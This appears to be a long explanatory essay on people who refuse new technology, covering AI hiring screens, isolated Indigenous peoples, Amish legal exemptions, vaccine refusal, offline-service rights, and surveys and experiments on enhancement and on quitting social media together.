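Employers increasingly use AI to sort applications before a person reads any. Someone who has never used a chatbot may therefore be rejected by an AI system, usually without ever finding out. Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals*, interviewed 17 job seekers in 2024. Participants said that the screening systems misrepresented their careers and made the process dehumanising. Some used their own AI tools to get past the filters, and some avoided particular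 AI systems to regain a sense of control.

Researchers interviewed these refusers, which is rare in this literature. But all 17 used digital tools to look for work, so none had withdrawn completely. The interviews also can't show how many jobs they missed by refusing, since there was no comparison group. Refusal may be especially harmful for blind applicants, who already struggle with websites that don't work with screen-reading software.

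*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The recruitment firm randomly assigned them to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the final decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI. About 5% of those assigned to the AI ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine.

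Roughly a fifth preferred a person when they risked nothing by choosing one, but only 5% walked out when the AI was the only way to the job. Those 5% are the clearest case here of people whom AI affected because they refused it, since they presumably lost that chance of work. The firm could have prevented this by keeping the human option.

Applicants who write their own résumés may face a further disadvantage. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models tend to rate résumés they wrote above equally good ones written by people. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those who wrote their own. An employer's real system might behave differently.

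If the effect is real, each new user slightly lowers the chances of those who refuse. Suppose that 100 equally good applicants compete for 10 places on a shortlist, and that AI users are 40% more likely than non-users to get one. As the number of users rises from 10 to 90, a non-user's chance falls from 9.6% to 7.4%, even though the non-user has done nothing differently. If all 100 use AI, each has a 10% chance, the same as when nobody used it.

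### What a community's own rules could block

A community's rules bind only its members, so they work best against changes that have to pass through a member's hands. This order runs from the easiest mechanism to block to the hardest:

| Mechanism | What the community could do itself | What would still get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot words and phrases | Keep its own language and limit outside media | Habits that members bring home from work |
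| Change started by a few members | Forbid or delay the technology before others depend on it | Effects of neighbours who share the same land or animals |
| AI screening of job applicants | Employ its members in its own businesses | Rejections of anyone who needs an outside job |
| Cheaper outside competitors | Buy from its own members and accept a lower income | Taxes, land prices and medical bills |
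| Loss of future members | Very little if outsiders bring up the children | Nearly all of it |
| Conquest | Almost nothing without force or a protector | All of it |

The Skolts' position in this order is debatable. No herding association made a rule about snowmobiles, so we don't know whether a rule would have worked. An association could have set the dates of roundups to suit skiers, or bought machines for everyone to share. But the richest members ran the associations, and they were the ones buying snowmobiles. An Amish church would have a better chance of making a rule work, because it doesn't leave the decision to whoever can afford a machine first.

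The Amish and the Haredim would have a lot of control over whether they lose members, because they bring up their own next generation. Deaf communities have much less control because hearing parents and doctors decide whether a deaf child gets a cochlear implant before the child has met a Deaf adult.

Outside competition is hard for a community to block. A village can forbid its members to buy machine-made chairs, but it can't make the town buy handmade ones. It could share income to spread the loss from falling sales, so that its poorest members wouldn't have to leave first.

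Conquest comes last because the invader doesn't recognise the community's rules at all. Nunuku's law, the Moriori ban on killing, did not bind the Māori who invaded the Chatham Islands in 1835. Because the Moriori had decided not to fight, only an outside power willing to act in time could have protected them.

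## Laws that let communities refuse

A stronger power can also protect people who refuse. Brazil keeps outsiders away from forests where isolated peoples live, and the United States Supreme Court has excused Amish teenagers from high school. Many refusals that have lasted into this century rely on this kind of permission, so their future depends on why governments grant it and when they take it back.

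### Peoples who avoid contact

Some Indigenous peoples know about the outside world but accept no lasting contact with it. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) lists at least 196 such peoples and groups in 10 countries, 124 of them in Brazil. Brazil's share is large partly because it counts every separate group, while most other countries count whole peoples. Oliveira's *Brasil tem 115 registros de povos indígenas isolados* (2026) reports a lower total from Funai, Brazil's federal agency for Indigenous peoples, which has 115 records of isolated groups. Funai has confirmed 29 and is still studying the other 86.

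These peoples come closer than anyone else to refusing modern technology altogether, but they are mostly avoiding the people who bring it. The anthropologist Glenn Shepard told Oliveira that rubber barons enslaved and killed Amazonian peoples around 1900, and that some groups fled and have avoided everyone since. Their isolation shows that a refusal can last a century, but it is weaker evidence of what they would think of a metal pot or a vaccine if strangers had never attacked them.

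For much of the twentieth century, Brazil sent expeditions to find isolated peoples and bring them into national life. Half of a people commonly died within a year of contact, even when the expedition brought doctors and medicine, according to a Survival International researcher quoted in Super's *Por que o Brasil não faz contato com povos indígenas isolados?* Isolated peoples had no immunity to influenza and other common infections. Funai, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, stopped seeking contact in 1987. Its staff respond if isolated people approach, but leave the choice to make contact to those people.

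Funai has to show that a group exists before it can protect their land. Its staff look for huts, gardens and footprints without approaching the people who left them. The agency can then close the area with a temporary order, and later mark out a permanent territory for the president to approve. This can take decades. Specialists confirmed in 1999 that the Kawahiva of the Pardo River existed, but the government began marking out their 410,000 hectares only in 2026, after repeated legal challenges from groups linked to agribusiness (Netto, 2026, *Official marking of land for Brazil’s uncontacted Kawahiva people begins*). Fábio Ribeiro, a former Funai official, complains in Gonçalves's *Brazil has highest number of isolated tribes, but protection is patchy* (2025) that the agency practically needs a photograph of isolated people to protect land, while a developer needs only a statement that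 nobody lives there.

The official record of enforcement is mixed. Funai's *Relatório de Gestão Integrado 2025* (2026) says that the agency inspected 169 Indigenous lands in 2025, twice its target. That total covers all Indigenous lands, and a brief visit counts as much as a long operation against illegal miners. Funai also closed about 538,000 hectares to protect a group on the Chandless river. It reports that it has too few staff and faces so many court cases that judges' orders often displace its own priorities. It planned to reduce the number of unconfirmed records from 86 to 82 and marked the target as met, but Oliveira still gives a figure of 86 for December 2026.

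Survival International, which has campaigned for Indigenous peoples since 1969 and describes its book as part of that fight, says logging threatens nearly 65% of the groups, mining more than 40% and agribusiness more than 20%. It warns that almost half the groups could be wiped out within ten years if nobody intervenes. Brazilian officials agree that the danger is growing, and a Funai coordinator told Gonçalves that pressure on these territories would increase exponentially. Gonçalves also cites a survey of 55 recorded groups, which found that areas under review for mining rare earths and other critical minerals surround 80% of them. These minerals are used in electronics, so people who have never seen a computer could lose their forest partly because others want more computers.

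In November 2026, between 15 and 20 isolated Awá people in the state of Maranhão approached a village of the neighbouring Guajajara, accepted food and went back into the forest. According to dnoticias.pt's *Brasil monta sala de crise após contacto de indígenas isolados* (2026), Brazil's minister for Indigenous peoples said it might be a call for help, because illegal loggers and miners can trap such groups. The government had already removed invaders from that territory once. Nobody yet knows why the Awá came, and Funai, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, says that one meeting doesn't mean they have given up their isolation.

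India protects the Sentinelese, who live on North Sentinel Island, about two hours by boat from the main island of the Andamans. There may be 50 to 150 of them. A 1956 regulation bars outsiders without a permit from entering their reserve, which extends 5 kilometres out to sea. The Government of India told parliament that the penalty is three years in prison for entering or filming, and seven for bringing in alcohol or explosives.

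The islanders also enforce the rule themselves. In 2018 they killed an American missionary, John Chau, with arrows. In April 2025 another American landed, left a coconut and a can of fizzy drink on the beach, and told police that he wanted to be a YouTube star. AFP's *Inde* reports that he spent 25 days in jail, paid a fine of about €150 and was expelled. The police chief expects more visitors like him.

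Anstice Justin, an anthropologist who joined official visits to North Sentinel Island between 1986 and 2004, thinks strict isolation can no longer work, and told AFP that organised contact is the only way to protect the Sentinelese from intruders. Two American anthropologists made a similar case for all isolated peoples in the journal *Science* in 2015. The argument depends on whether governments can keep strangers out. If strangers will arrive anyway, a visit planned by doctors should kill fewer people than an accidental one. But planned contact would cause avoidable deaths if a coastguard can stop nearly all intruders. Brazil's doctors failed to prevent deaths from planned contact before 1987.

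India also gives up little by leaving North Sentinel alone. The 1956 regulation covers the Shompen of Great Nicobar, in the same archipelago, most of whom also avoid contact. But the government wants a port on their island and has begun building it, along with an airport and housing. Survival International says this will take land from the Shompen and that the government is disregarding its own policy for them.

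### School and Social Security

The Amish live under the same laws as their neighbors, so they have had to ask for exemptions. They won their most important case, *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, in 1972. Wisconsin required children to attend school until age 16. Jonas Yoder and two other fathers stopped sending theirs after the eighth grade, at 14 or 15, and a court fined each of them $5.

Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the Supreme Court, first found that the fathers' objection was religious, because faith and daily life are inseparable for the Amish. High school would teach their children to compete and seek worldly success, and would take them away during the years when they learn farm work and decide whether to join the church. An expert had testified that this could destroy the community.

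The state therefore needed a very strong reason to insist. Wisconsin argued that democracy needs educated citizens and that people must be able to support themselves. Burger accepted both aims but doubted that one or two more years of school would do much for either, since the Amish trained their children at home, obeyed the law and looked after their own poor. Wisconsin also worried about children who would later leave the community. Burger called this speculative and thought that hard-working people with practical skills would find jobs. That was a fair assumption in 1972, but it would be weaker if machines took over practical work.

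Burger also limited who could use the ruling. He relied on three centuries of Amish history and wrote that few other groups could make such a case. Henry David Thoreau, who went to live by Walden Pond, would not have qualified, because his choice was "philosophical and personal rather than religious". People who founded a village next year to live without AI for secular reasons would be in Thoreau's position.

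The Amish had already won a different exemption from Congress. They regard caring for the old as a duty of the church and object to insurance, including Social Security, the federal pension system. In 1961 tax officials seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer who would not pay the Social Security tax. In 1965 Congress excused self-employed members of sects that oppose insurance from the tax, provided the sect has existed since 1950 and supports its own dependants. Members who claim the exemption must give up the benefits.

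Edwin Lee, an Amish carpenter in Pennsylvania, employed other Amish men and refused to pay Social Security taxes for them. The exemption for self-employed Amish didn't cover him as an employer. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Supreme Court agreed that the tax conflicted with his faith but unanimously ruled against him. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the tax system could not function if each religion could withhold money for things it opposed. He added that people who choose to go into business can't impose the limits of their faith on others in that business, and that exempting an employer would impose his religion on his workers.

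Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result. He noted that exempting the Amish would cost almost nothing, since they would also give up their pensions, but he worried about other groups that might ask next. Congress could write a narrower exemption than a court could, and in 1988 it exempted Amish employers whose workers share their faith. An Amish workshop that sells to outsiders still has to follow most business rules. If a future safety law required an AI to inspect every staircase, the workshop would have little chance of winning an exemption in court under *Lee*.

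In 1990 the Supreme Court decided that a neutral law that applies to everybody usually needs no religious exceptions, though Congress and many states later restored some protection. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Court let religious parents in Maryland withdraw their children from lessons that used storybooks with gay and transgender characters. It relied heavily on *Yoder* and rejected the idea that *Yoder* was a special exception for the Amish. Parents with a religious objection to AI tutors in public schools may therefore have a better argument than they had in 2024.

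### When refusal spreads disease

Burger noted in *Yoder* that nobody claimed the missed schooling harmed the children's health or endangered the public. Refusing vaccination can do both, and the Supreme Court has let states require vaccination since 1905. Every state requires certain vaccines for schoolchildren, but most allow religious exemptions.

In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects roughly 15 others. An outbreak shrinks if each patient infects fewer than one new person, so no more than about one person in 15, or 7%, can be unprotected. If 1% of a state's children are unvaccinated and spread evenly, measles will soon die out wherever it arrives, but if they all attend the same few schools, it can infect nearly every child there. Close-knit communities that refuse vaccines are therefore especially exposed, even when they are a tiny part of the population.

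In 2014, Amish men returning from aid work in the Philippines brought measles to Ohio. It infected 383 people, nearly all of them Amish. In response, more than 10,000 people were vaccinated, many of them Amish, which suggests that a good number of the Amish had never firmly objected to vaccines. In 2025, an outbreak that began in a Mennonite community in West Texas infected 762 people and killed two unvaccinated children, aged six and eight. The local churches had no rule against vaccines. The United States had more than 2,000 measles cases that year, the most since 1992.

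Outbreaks have led some states to withdraw exemptions from school vaccine requirements. California ended exemptions based on belief in 2015, after measles spread from Disneyland. New York ended its religious exemption in 2019, after an outbreak mostly among Orthodox Jews, and later fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000 for admitting unvaccinated pupils. The schools lost in a federal appeals court in March 2025. In December the Supreme Court set that decision aside and told the lower court to reconsider the case in light of *Mahmoud*. Florida's government, meanwhile, announced that it wanted to end all school vaccine requirements. Politics, as well as the danger to others, affects how much refusal a state allows.

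### Living offline and asking for a human

People who accept technology in general may still want to buy a train ticket without a smartphone, or have a person decide on their loan. Europe has done the most to give such people rights. In 2023, 94% of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved a constitutional right to digital integrity, which includes a right to an offline life. In July 2025, a Frankfurt court ruled that Germany's national railway could not require an email address or mobile number from people buying its discount tickets. The railway argued that customers had consented, but the judges gave that consent little weight because the company dominated the market.

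Spain passed a law in December 2025 that gives customers of large companies the right to speak to a person, but it doesn't stop that person from reading out an AI's answer.

European data protection law goes further for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. People have a right not to have these made entirely by machine, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that someone refused a phone contract because of an automated credit check must get an understandable explanation of how the check used their data. Britain loosened its version of the law the same year. Companies there may now make most such decisions by machine, as long as the person affected can ask for a human to review the decision.

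From January 2027, California will generally require large businesses to let people opt out when software replaces human judgement in decisions about jobs, loans, housing or medical care. In many cases, though, a business can offer an appeal to a human instead. An appeal helps less if someone objects to AI on principle, because they can appeal only after the AI has made a decision about them.

These rights belong to individuals, and most of them require somebody to keep a second service running. This makes small numbers a disadvantage, when they are usually an advantage. An exemption from Social Security costs the state less if fewer people claim it, but a staffed ticket office costs nearly the same however many people use it. If the office costs €200,000 a year and serves 10,000 people, it costs €20 per person. If only 100 people still come, it costs €2,000 per person, and the railway will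 ask to close it. Offline services are safest while they are also used by people who are old, poor or simply annoyed by the online version. A religious community could keep offline services for longer by running its own.

### Children who did not choose

Governments have mostly tolerated refusal by groups that are small, easy to identify and can be excused with little burden on others. All three conditions can work against children. An identifiable group usually raises its own children, so a state that excuses the group also makes that choice for children too young to agree to it.

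In his partial dissent in *Yoder*, Justice William O. Douglas objected that only one of the children, Frieda Yoder, had told the court that she herself didn't want to go to high school. He thought judges should ask the others, since a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut. Chief Justice Burger answered that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents, and that nobody had shown that any child disagreed with them. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later discussed the case in an essay on what he called a child's right to an open future, the idea that adults should not close off choices a child could make once grown.

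No upbringing keeps every future open. A child who spends her teens in a large high school may lose the chance to become a contented Amish farmer, and if enough children go to such schools, there may be no Amish community left for the others to join. Nozick wanted somebody to tell children about the alternatives, but for isolated peoples, even a visit from an outsider could be fatal. A Sentinelese mother with a sick baby can't ask for a doctor without exposing everyone on the island to infection, so the group's refusal binds her as well as the child.

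It matters whether the child can make up the loss later. Someone who leaves the Amish at 20 can still study for a high school certificate, but the deaths of two unvaccinated children from measles in Texas can't be undone. By this test, keeping a child away from an AI tutor is closer to ending school early, as in *Yoder*, than to refusing the measles vaccine, as long as an adult who leaves the community can still catch up.

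## Who says they would enhance their minds, and who does

Most Americans tell pollsters they would turn down a brain implant. Almost none of them has ever had the choice, so it helps to compare their answers with what people do about the enhancements they can already get.

### Brain implants and edited babies

For *AI and Human Enhancement*, Rainie, Funk and colleagues (2022) surveyed 10,260 American adults for the Pew Research Center in November 2021. They told a random half of them that surgeons might one day implant brain chips that let people process information far more quickly and accurately, then asked whether they would personally want one if they had the opportunity. Of those asked, only 6% definitely wanted one and 14% probably did, while half definitely didn't.

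Another question was about changing an embryo's DNA, which many countries forbid, to greatly reduce a baby's risk of serious disease. Almost half would want this for their own baby:

| Group | Want the implant | Want gene editing for their baby |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All adults | 20% | 48% |
| Men | 28% | 54% |
| Women | 13% | 43% |
| High religious commitment | 11% | 29% |
| Low religious commitment | 32% | 64% |

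Pew measures religious commitment by how important religion is to people and how often they pray and attend services. Two-thirds of the least religious Americans would also refuse the implant, so religion can't be the only reason for saying no. In a congregation of 200 of the most religious adults, about 22 would want the implant. Whether the congregation stayed free of implants would depend on its rules and on how much those 22 cared about the rules.

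Support depended heavily on the purpose. About 77% favoured brain implants that help paralysed people move, but only 25% favoured implants for searching the internet by thought. Among the most religious, 57% supported gene editing to treat an illness somebody already has. Of all adults, 5% wanted parents to be able to edit a baby's genes to make the baby more attractive.

The surgery itself put many people off. When a question mentioned faster thinking but not how people would get it, 47% said the idea excited them. About 53% would find implants more acceptable without surgery, and 59% would if people could turn the effects off. If Kurzweil is right that merging with AI won't require surgery, a survey about implants may be a poor guide to how many people would refuse.

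Rainie and colleagues also found that 60% of adults expected most people to feel pressure to get an implant if implants became common. Since 78% wouldn't want one, at least 38% must hold both views. They may be wrong about the pressure, but they don't assume that everyone could simply ignore the technology.

In 2019 and 2020, Pew asked people in 20 countries and territories about gene editing. In most of them, majorities accepted editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease but thought doing so to make the baby more intelligent took technology too far. India was the clearest exception, with wide support for both.

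### Choosing an embryo for college

*Public views on polygenic screening of embryos* (Meyer, Tan and colleagues, 2023) is about a service that companies already sell. Couples who have IVF often have several embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and combine the tiny effects of many common variants into a score, such as one for how far the child is likely to go in education. The parents then choose an embryo, and nobody alters its genes.

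In January 2022, Meyer and colleagues asked 6,823 people from a nationally representative American panel about one of three services, chosen at random: embryo screening, gene editing, or a preparation course for the SAT, a college admissions test. Participants had to assume that the service was free and would raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3%, roughly the rate among American high-school seniors, to 5%. Those asked about a genetic service also had to assume that it was safe and that they were already having IVF.

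| | SAT course | Embryo screening | Gene editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No moral objection | 76% | 58% | 41% |
| Average stated chance of using it | 69% | 43% | 34% |
| Put their chance above 50% | 68% | 38% | 28% |
| Average chance, under 35 | 72% | 48% | 41% |
| Average chance, with a bachelor's degree | 78% | 48% | 38% |

The moral question mentioned medical and other uses, so some people who accepted embryo screening may have been thinking of disease. Adults under 35 had much the same moral views as older adults but were more willing to use the services, perhaps because they are still having children. Graduates were more willing to use the services and less likely to object to them. If graduates also used screening more often, the gap between families could widen over several generations.

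The experiment also tested whether people are more likely to say they would use a service if they think most others do. Meyer and colleagues told half the participants that 10% of people in their position used the service, and the other half that 90% did. The higher figure raised the average stated chance of using it by 5 percentage points for embryo screening and by 4 for each of the other two services. All three effects were statistically significant but small. If the effect is proportional, a 10-point rise in the share of people using a service would raise the average stated chance by less than 1 percentage point. That effect is much too weak on its own to turn a minority practice into a universal one.

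Reading a sentence in a questionnaire is a weak substitute for watching the neighbours' children get ahead, though. If the number of college places is fixed, each user lowers everyone else's chances, as with the AI-written résumés. Suppose 43% of families use screening and it makes their children five-thirds as likely as other children to get a place. A non-user's chance falls from 3% to about 2.3%, and a user's rises to only 3.9%. Parents could therefore feel pressure to use a service that doesn't benefit them as a group.

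Some of the assumptions probably made people more willing than they would be in practice, because IVF is expensive and unpleasant and gene editing isn't safe. But participants might have been more eager to avoid a disease than to gain two percentage points at college admissions. UCLA Anderson Review adds that short answers about a complicated technology can't replace considered judgements, and that the same people might not want screening once they knew more.

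*Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* (Furrer et al., 2024), an American survey, found that about three-quarters of respondents approved of screening embryos for disease, but only about a third approved of screening for traits such as intelligence. Approval was much lower in a smaller group that saw a list of possible harms before answering.

Evidence from other countries is older. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2016 survey with respondents in 185 countries, in which 18% agreed with gene editing for intelligence. They also cite a 2017 survey of 11 countries, which found very little interest in editing children for better memory and learning, with little variation between countries. They think interest abroad may now be as high as in the United States, but they can't show this from their own data because they surveyed only Americans and described a free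 service with a stated benefit.

### Religious reasons to refuse

Catholic leaders object to some kinds of enhancement, but they don't reject technology. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, describes scientific and technical skill as a gift from God that people should use. It says that AI performs tasks but cannot think, and that human intelligence belongs to a whole person with a body, relationships and a desire for truth. If so, a superintelligence could beat people at every task and still lack much of what the Vatican means by intelligence. A Catholic who accepts this has less reason to feel inferior to the machine, and so less reason to want an implant to keep up with it.

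*Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026), by the International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican, regards the wish to go beyond oneself as part of human nature. The Commission approves of pursuing this wish by growing closer to God through grace, but objects to using technology to replace the human being with something else. It worries that the search for a superhuman condition could end in a subhuman one. It also thinks tools change the people who use them. People who build motorways, for example, soon arrange their work and family lives around them, and the Commission expects technologies that affect thinking to change people more deeply.

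Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) reports his warning that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel that concentrates power, weakens truth and turns people into data points. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* reports that he also considers transhumanism, the project of using technology to escape human limits, harmful to human dignity. But the International Theological Commission describes his general attitude to technology as critical openness. Unlike the rabbis of Skver, he hasn't told his followers to give up AI.

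Jewish law gives doctors broad permission to heal, and saving a life overrides nearly every other commandment. Many rabbis therefore allow married couples to use IVF and to test embryos for serious disease. Surgery on healthy people is more contentious because Jewish law forbids people to wound themselves without good reason. Eliezer Waldenberg and Moshe Feinstein, two leading twentieth-century authorities, disagreed about cosmetic surgery. Waldenberg opposed it, arguing that the permission to heal doesn't cover changing a healthy person's looks. Feinstein allowed it in a case where it would benefit the patient, reasoning that the ban was aimed at harmful or degrading injuries. A rabbi who followed Feinstein could allow a safe brain implant, but one who followed Waldenberg probably could not.

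Many Muslim scholars make a similar distinction, partly because of a verse in the Qur'an that condemns altering God's creation. In 1998 the Islamic Fiqh Council, a body of jurists in Mecca, permitted genetic engineering to prevent or treat disease but not to "improve" the human race. Sunni jurists commonly allow IVF if the egg and sperm come from a married couple, while some Shia authorities also allow donors. Neither Judaism nor Sunni Islam has a single authority like the pope, so communities could reach different rulings on the same implant.

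Religious leaders in all three traditions would need to decide where treatment ends and enhancement begins. Erler and Müller point out that a vaccine is both, because it protects health by giving people an immunity they would not normally have. A rabbi, imam or priest might approve an implant that slowed memory loss in old age as medicine, but it would raise the same problem if it worked so well that a woman of 80 remembered more than she had at 30.

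### Sandel on gifts, Buchanan on shared benefits

The philosopher Michael Sandel argues against enhancement on largely secular grounds in *The Case Against Perfection* (2007). He thinks the main problem is a desire for mastery, which would remain even if enhancements were safe and everyone could afford them. In his view, people don't fully earn their talents and parents don't choose their children's traits, and parents who accept this learn to love a child they didn't design. He fears that parents who select traits would lose this openness and be to blame for whatever they chose or failed to choose.

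He also expects solidarity to weaken. People share the costs of illness through insurance partly because nobody knows who will fall ill. If successful people had good genes by design, they could think of themselves as self-made and feel they owed nothing to the less fortunate.

Critics reply that a child's cancer is also unchosen, and nobody thinks parents should accept it as a gift. Sandel answers that medicine restores a child's natural abilities rather than overriding them, which again requires drawing the difficult line between treatment and enhancement. He also sees the same urge for control in parents who push their children through constant coaching, so he might be as uneasy about the 76% who accept SAT courses as about the 58% who accept embryo screening.

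Allen Buchanan, another philosopher, defends enhancement in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011). He compares it with literacy, arithmetic and science, which greatly increased what human minds could do. These skills began with small groups, spread widely, and helped even people who never learned them, since someone who can't read can still take a medicine that readers discovered. Like reading, an enhancement can also be more useful to each person when others have it. Buchanan therefore expects governments to promote enhancements that make people more productive, much as they promote schooling. He doesn't think enhancements will spread widely on their own, and he has proposed an international institution to get useful inventions to poor people faster.

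His argument is strongest for enhancements that create something new, such as a cure, and weakest where people compete for a fixed number of prizes, such as college places. People who refuse enhancement might get better medicine from their neighbours' improved minds, but a government that regards enhancement as a kind of schooling may want to make it compulsory. Buchanan has himself written about how an economy can come to require abilities that some people lack. The man who can't read may owe his health to people who can, but he has trouble finding a job because employers now assume that everyone can read.

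### What people use already

Healthy people have had access to one kind of cognitive enhancement for decades. Doctors prescribe stimulants such as Ritalin and Adderall for attention disorders, and modafinil for sleep disorders, but some students and workers take them to concentrate. In the United States, about 1.4% of people aged 12 and over misused prescription stimulants in 2023, though not always to study, according to the government's annual drug survey. Non-medical use of amphetamines such as Adderall at American colleges peaked at about one student in ten in the early 2010s. A decade later, it had fallen by more than half. But more adults now get prescriptions, so some of this use may now be prescribed.

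The drugs don't help healthy people much. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts et al., 2020) combined the results of many trials and found a small benefit from methylphenidate (Ritalin), a smaller one from modafinil, and no clear benefit from amphetamine. The largest average effect would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

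Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 healthy adults each of the three drugs and a placebo on different days, and asked them to solve a difficult problem, choosing the most valuable set of objects that would fit within a weight limit. On the drugs, people worked longer and tried more moves, but their choices were worse. Several who did better than average on the placebo did worse than average on a drug. So people who avoid these drugs may have no moral objection to them, and may be right that they aren't worth taking.

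Brain implants are still medical treatments. Neuralink, Musk's company, said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials, and its patients have had paralysis or similar conditions. If 20% of American adults want an implant for faster thinking, that is roughly 50 million people, but no company sells one. Companies do sell headsets that read brain activity from outside the skull, though Erler and Müller cite concerns that the makers exaggerate the benefits. A headset may not distinguish a pupil concentrating on homework from one concentrating on a phone.

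Embryo screening has moved faster. In 2025 two American companies, Nucleus and Herasight, began offering parents predictions of their embryos' intelligence. British clinics are not allowed to choose embryos by these predictions, but some patients have obtained their embryos' genetic data and sent it to an American company. Nobody publishes a reliable count of users. IVF accounts for about 2.6% of American births, so even if 38% of those parents chose screening, only about 1% of American babies would come from screened embryos. The share could grow if fertile couples began using IVF to choose an embryo. The benefit is modest so far. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated that picking the best of ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points on average.

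Far more people already use AI, which can help them write, plan and calculate. A chatbot is a tool rather than an enhancement, but it can give people who want to think faster some of the benefit of an implant without an operation. Demand for implants may therefore stay low, even among people who don't object to them.

### When members ignore the rule, and when they obey

The Catholic Church forbids contraception and IVF, but its members mostly ignore the ban on contraception. The Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health, reported in 2011 that 68% of American Catholic women at risk of an unwanted pregnancy used sterilisation, hormones or an intrauterine device. Only 2% used the natural methods that the Church allows. In a 2025 Pew survey, 84% of American Catholics said the Church should permit contraception and 83% said it should permit IVF. Most of them disagree with their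 bishops rather than breaking a rule they accept, so a Church's official teaching on brain implants may be a poor guide to what its members will do.

The American public changed its mind about IVF very quickly. Meyer and colleagues cite a 1969 Harris poll in which most people objected to it, at a time when the American Medical Association wanted a moratorium on the research. In 1978, a month after the first IVF baby was born, more than 60% supported it and said they would consider using it. The birth of a healthy baby had apparently eased many of the fears people had when they could only imagine the procedure. By 2022, only 6% called it morally wrong.

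Jehovah's Witnesses have kept a much harder rule. They have about nine million active members, and since 1945 their leaders have taught that the Bible forbids transfusions of other people's blood. A Witness who accepts one and doesn't repent loses membership, and usually the company of family and friends who are still Witnesses. Some members break the rule or would if they had to. About a tenth of 61 pregnant Witnesses in a New York hospital's records, published in 2004, were willing to accept any blood product. But most Witnesses refuse transfusions even when they could die, and surgeons have developed ways of operating without donated blood, partly for them.

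The rule against contraception is easier to break unnoticed than the rule against transfusions. A couple can use contraception for 20 years without their priest knowing, but a transfusion happens in a hospital, often with relatives present and a church committee ready to advise. Somebody would probably find out about a brain implant too, since it requires surgery. Embryo screening and private conversations with an AI are easier to hide. A religious community could therefore keep out implants for generations and still fail to stop its members from using AI at home.

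### Predicting the use of products that barely exist

Surveys can be badly wrong about demand. Before there was a genetic test for Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, most people at risk told researchers they would want to take one. Once it was available, only about a fifth or fewer did in most countries. The disease had no cure, and many decided they would rather not know. Surveys can also err in the other direction, as the 1969 polls gave little hint of how popular IVF would become. A figure like Pew's 20% could therefore be much too high or much too low, depending on whether the first implants in healthy people work and whether they seriously hurt anyone.

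Comparisons between groups and uses are probably more reliable than the percentages. Support for treating illness is consistently higher than support for enhancing healthy people, and religious Americans were more reluctant in both 2016 and 2021. In both years, 48% wanted gene editing to protect their own baby from disease. The share who would refuse a brain chip rose from about two-thirds to 78%, though Pew had changed the wording slightly. Such steady answers suggest that people were expressing a real attitude, but toward a product that didn't yet exist and that 62% had never heard of.

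National surveys also provide little information about the communities most likely to refuse. An online panel of 10,000 Americans would include perhaps a dozen Amish people if the Amish joined at the same rate as everyone else, and they surely join at a lower rate. Even a perfect sample of individuals couldn't show what a church would decide after its members discussed the question, or how many of them would then obey.

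Rainie and colleagues found that 29% of Americans under 30 would want the implant, compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over. But once the researchers accounted for religious commitment, education and gender, the youngest and oldest adults were about equally willing, so refusal may not fade as the older group dies. If the pattern holds for real implants, a community that keeps its children in the faith could keep most of them away from implants too.

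## Experiments on why people adopt

A student who spends two hours a day on Instagram may enjoy it, or may use it only because they fear being the one person who misses what happens there. Usage figures look the same in both cases, so they can't show whether people want a technology to exist.

For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, economists asked American adults how much they would need to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. The average rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. The median in the second survey was $11.40, so half the respondents would have accepted that much or less. These amounts don't show whether people would prefer that chatbots didn't exist, because respondents were pricing a month in which everyone else kept theirs. Someone who feared falling behind colleagues could ask for a large sum and still wish that nobody had a chatbot.

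### Quitting alone and quitting together

To separate these motives, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues ran an experiment with American college students in the summer of 2023, described in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024). Their main sample included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

Each student first chose between keeping the app and leaving it for four weeks in return for money, while everyone else stayed on it. The researchers changed the offer until they had narrowed the lowest amount the student would accept to a range of $20. Students had a reason to answer honestly, because if the researchers selected them, a computer would draw an offer and they would receive it only if it was at least the amount they had named. Someone who needed $50 but asked for $80 would miss an offer of $60.

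The researchers then told students that they would organise a mass break from the app at any university where they could recruit two-thirds of the students. They asked users to name a price for quitting if every other participant had also received an offer to quit. Finally, they asked students to choose between closing every participant's account, including their own, and leaving things as they were. Students who preferred to close the accounts then chose between doing so and receiving various sums of money, which showed how much they would give up to have everyone quit.

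| | TikTok | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average payment users needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment if others also had offers to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |
| Non-users who would pay for everyone to quit | 83% | 56% |

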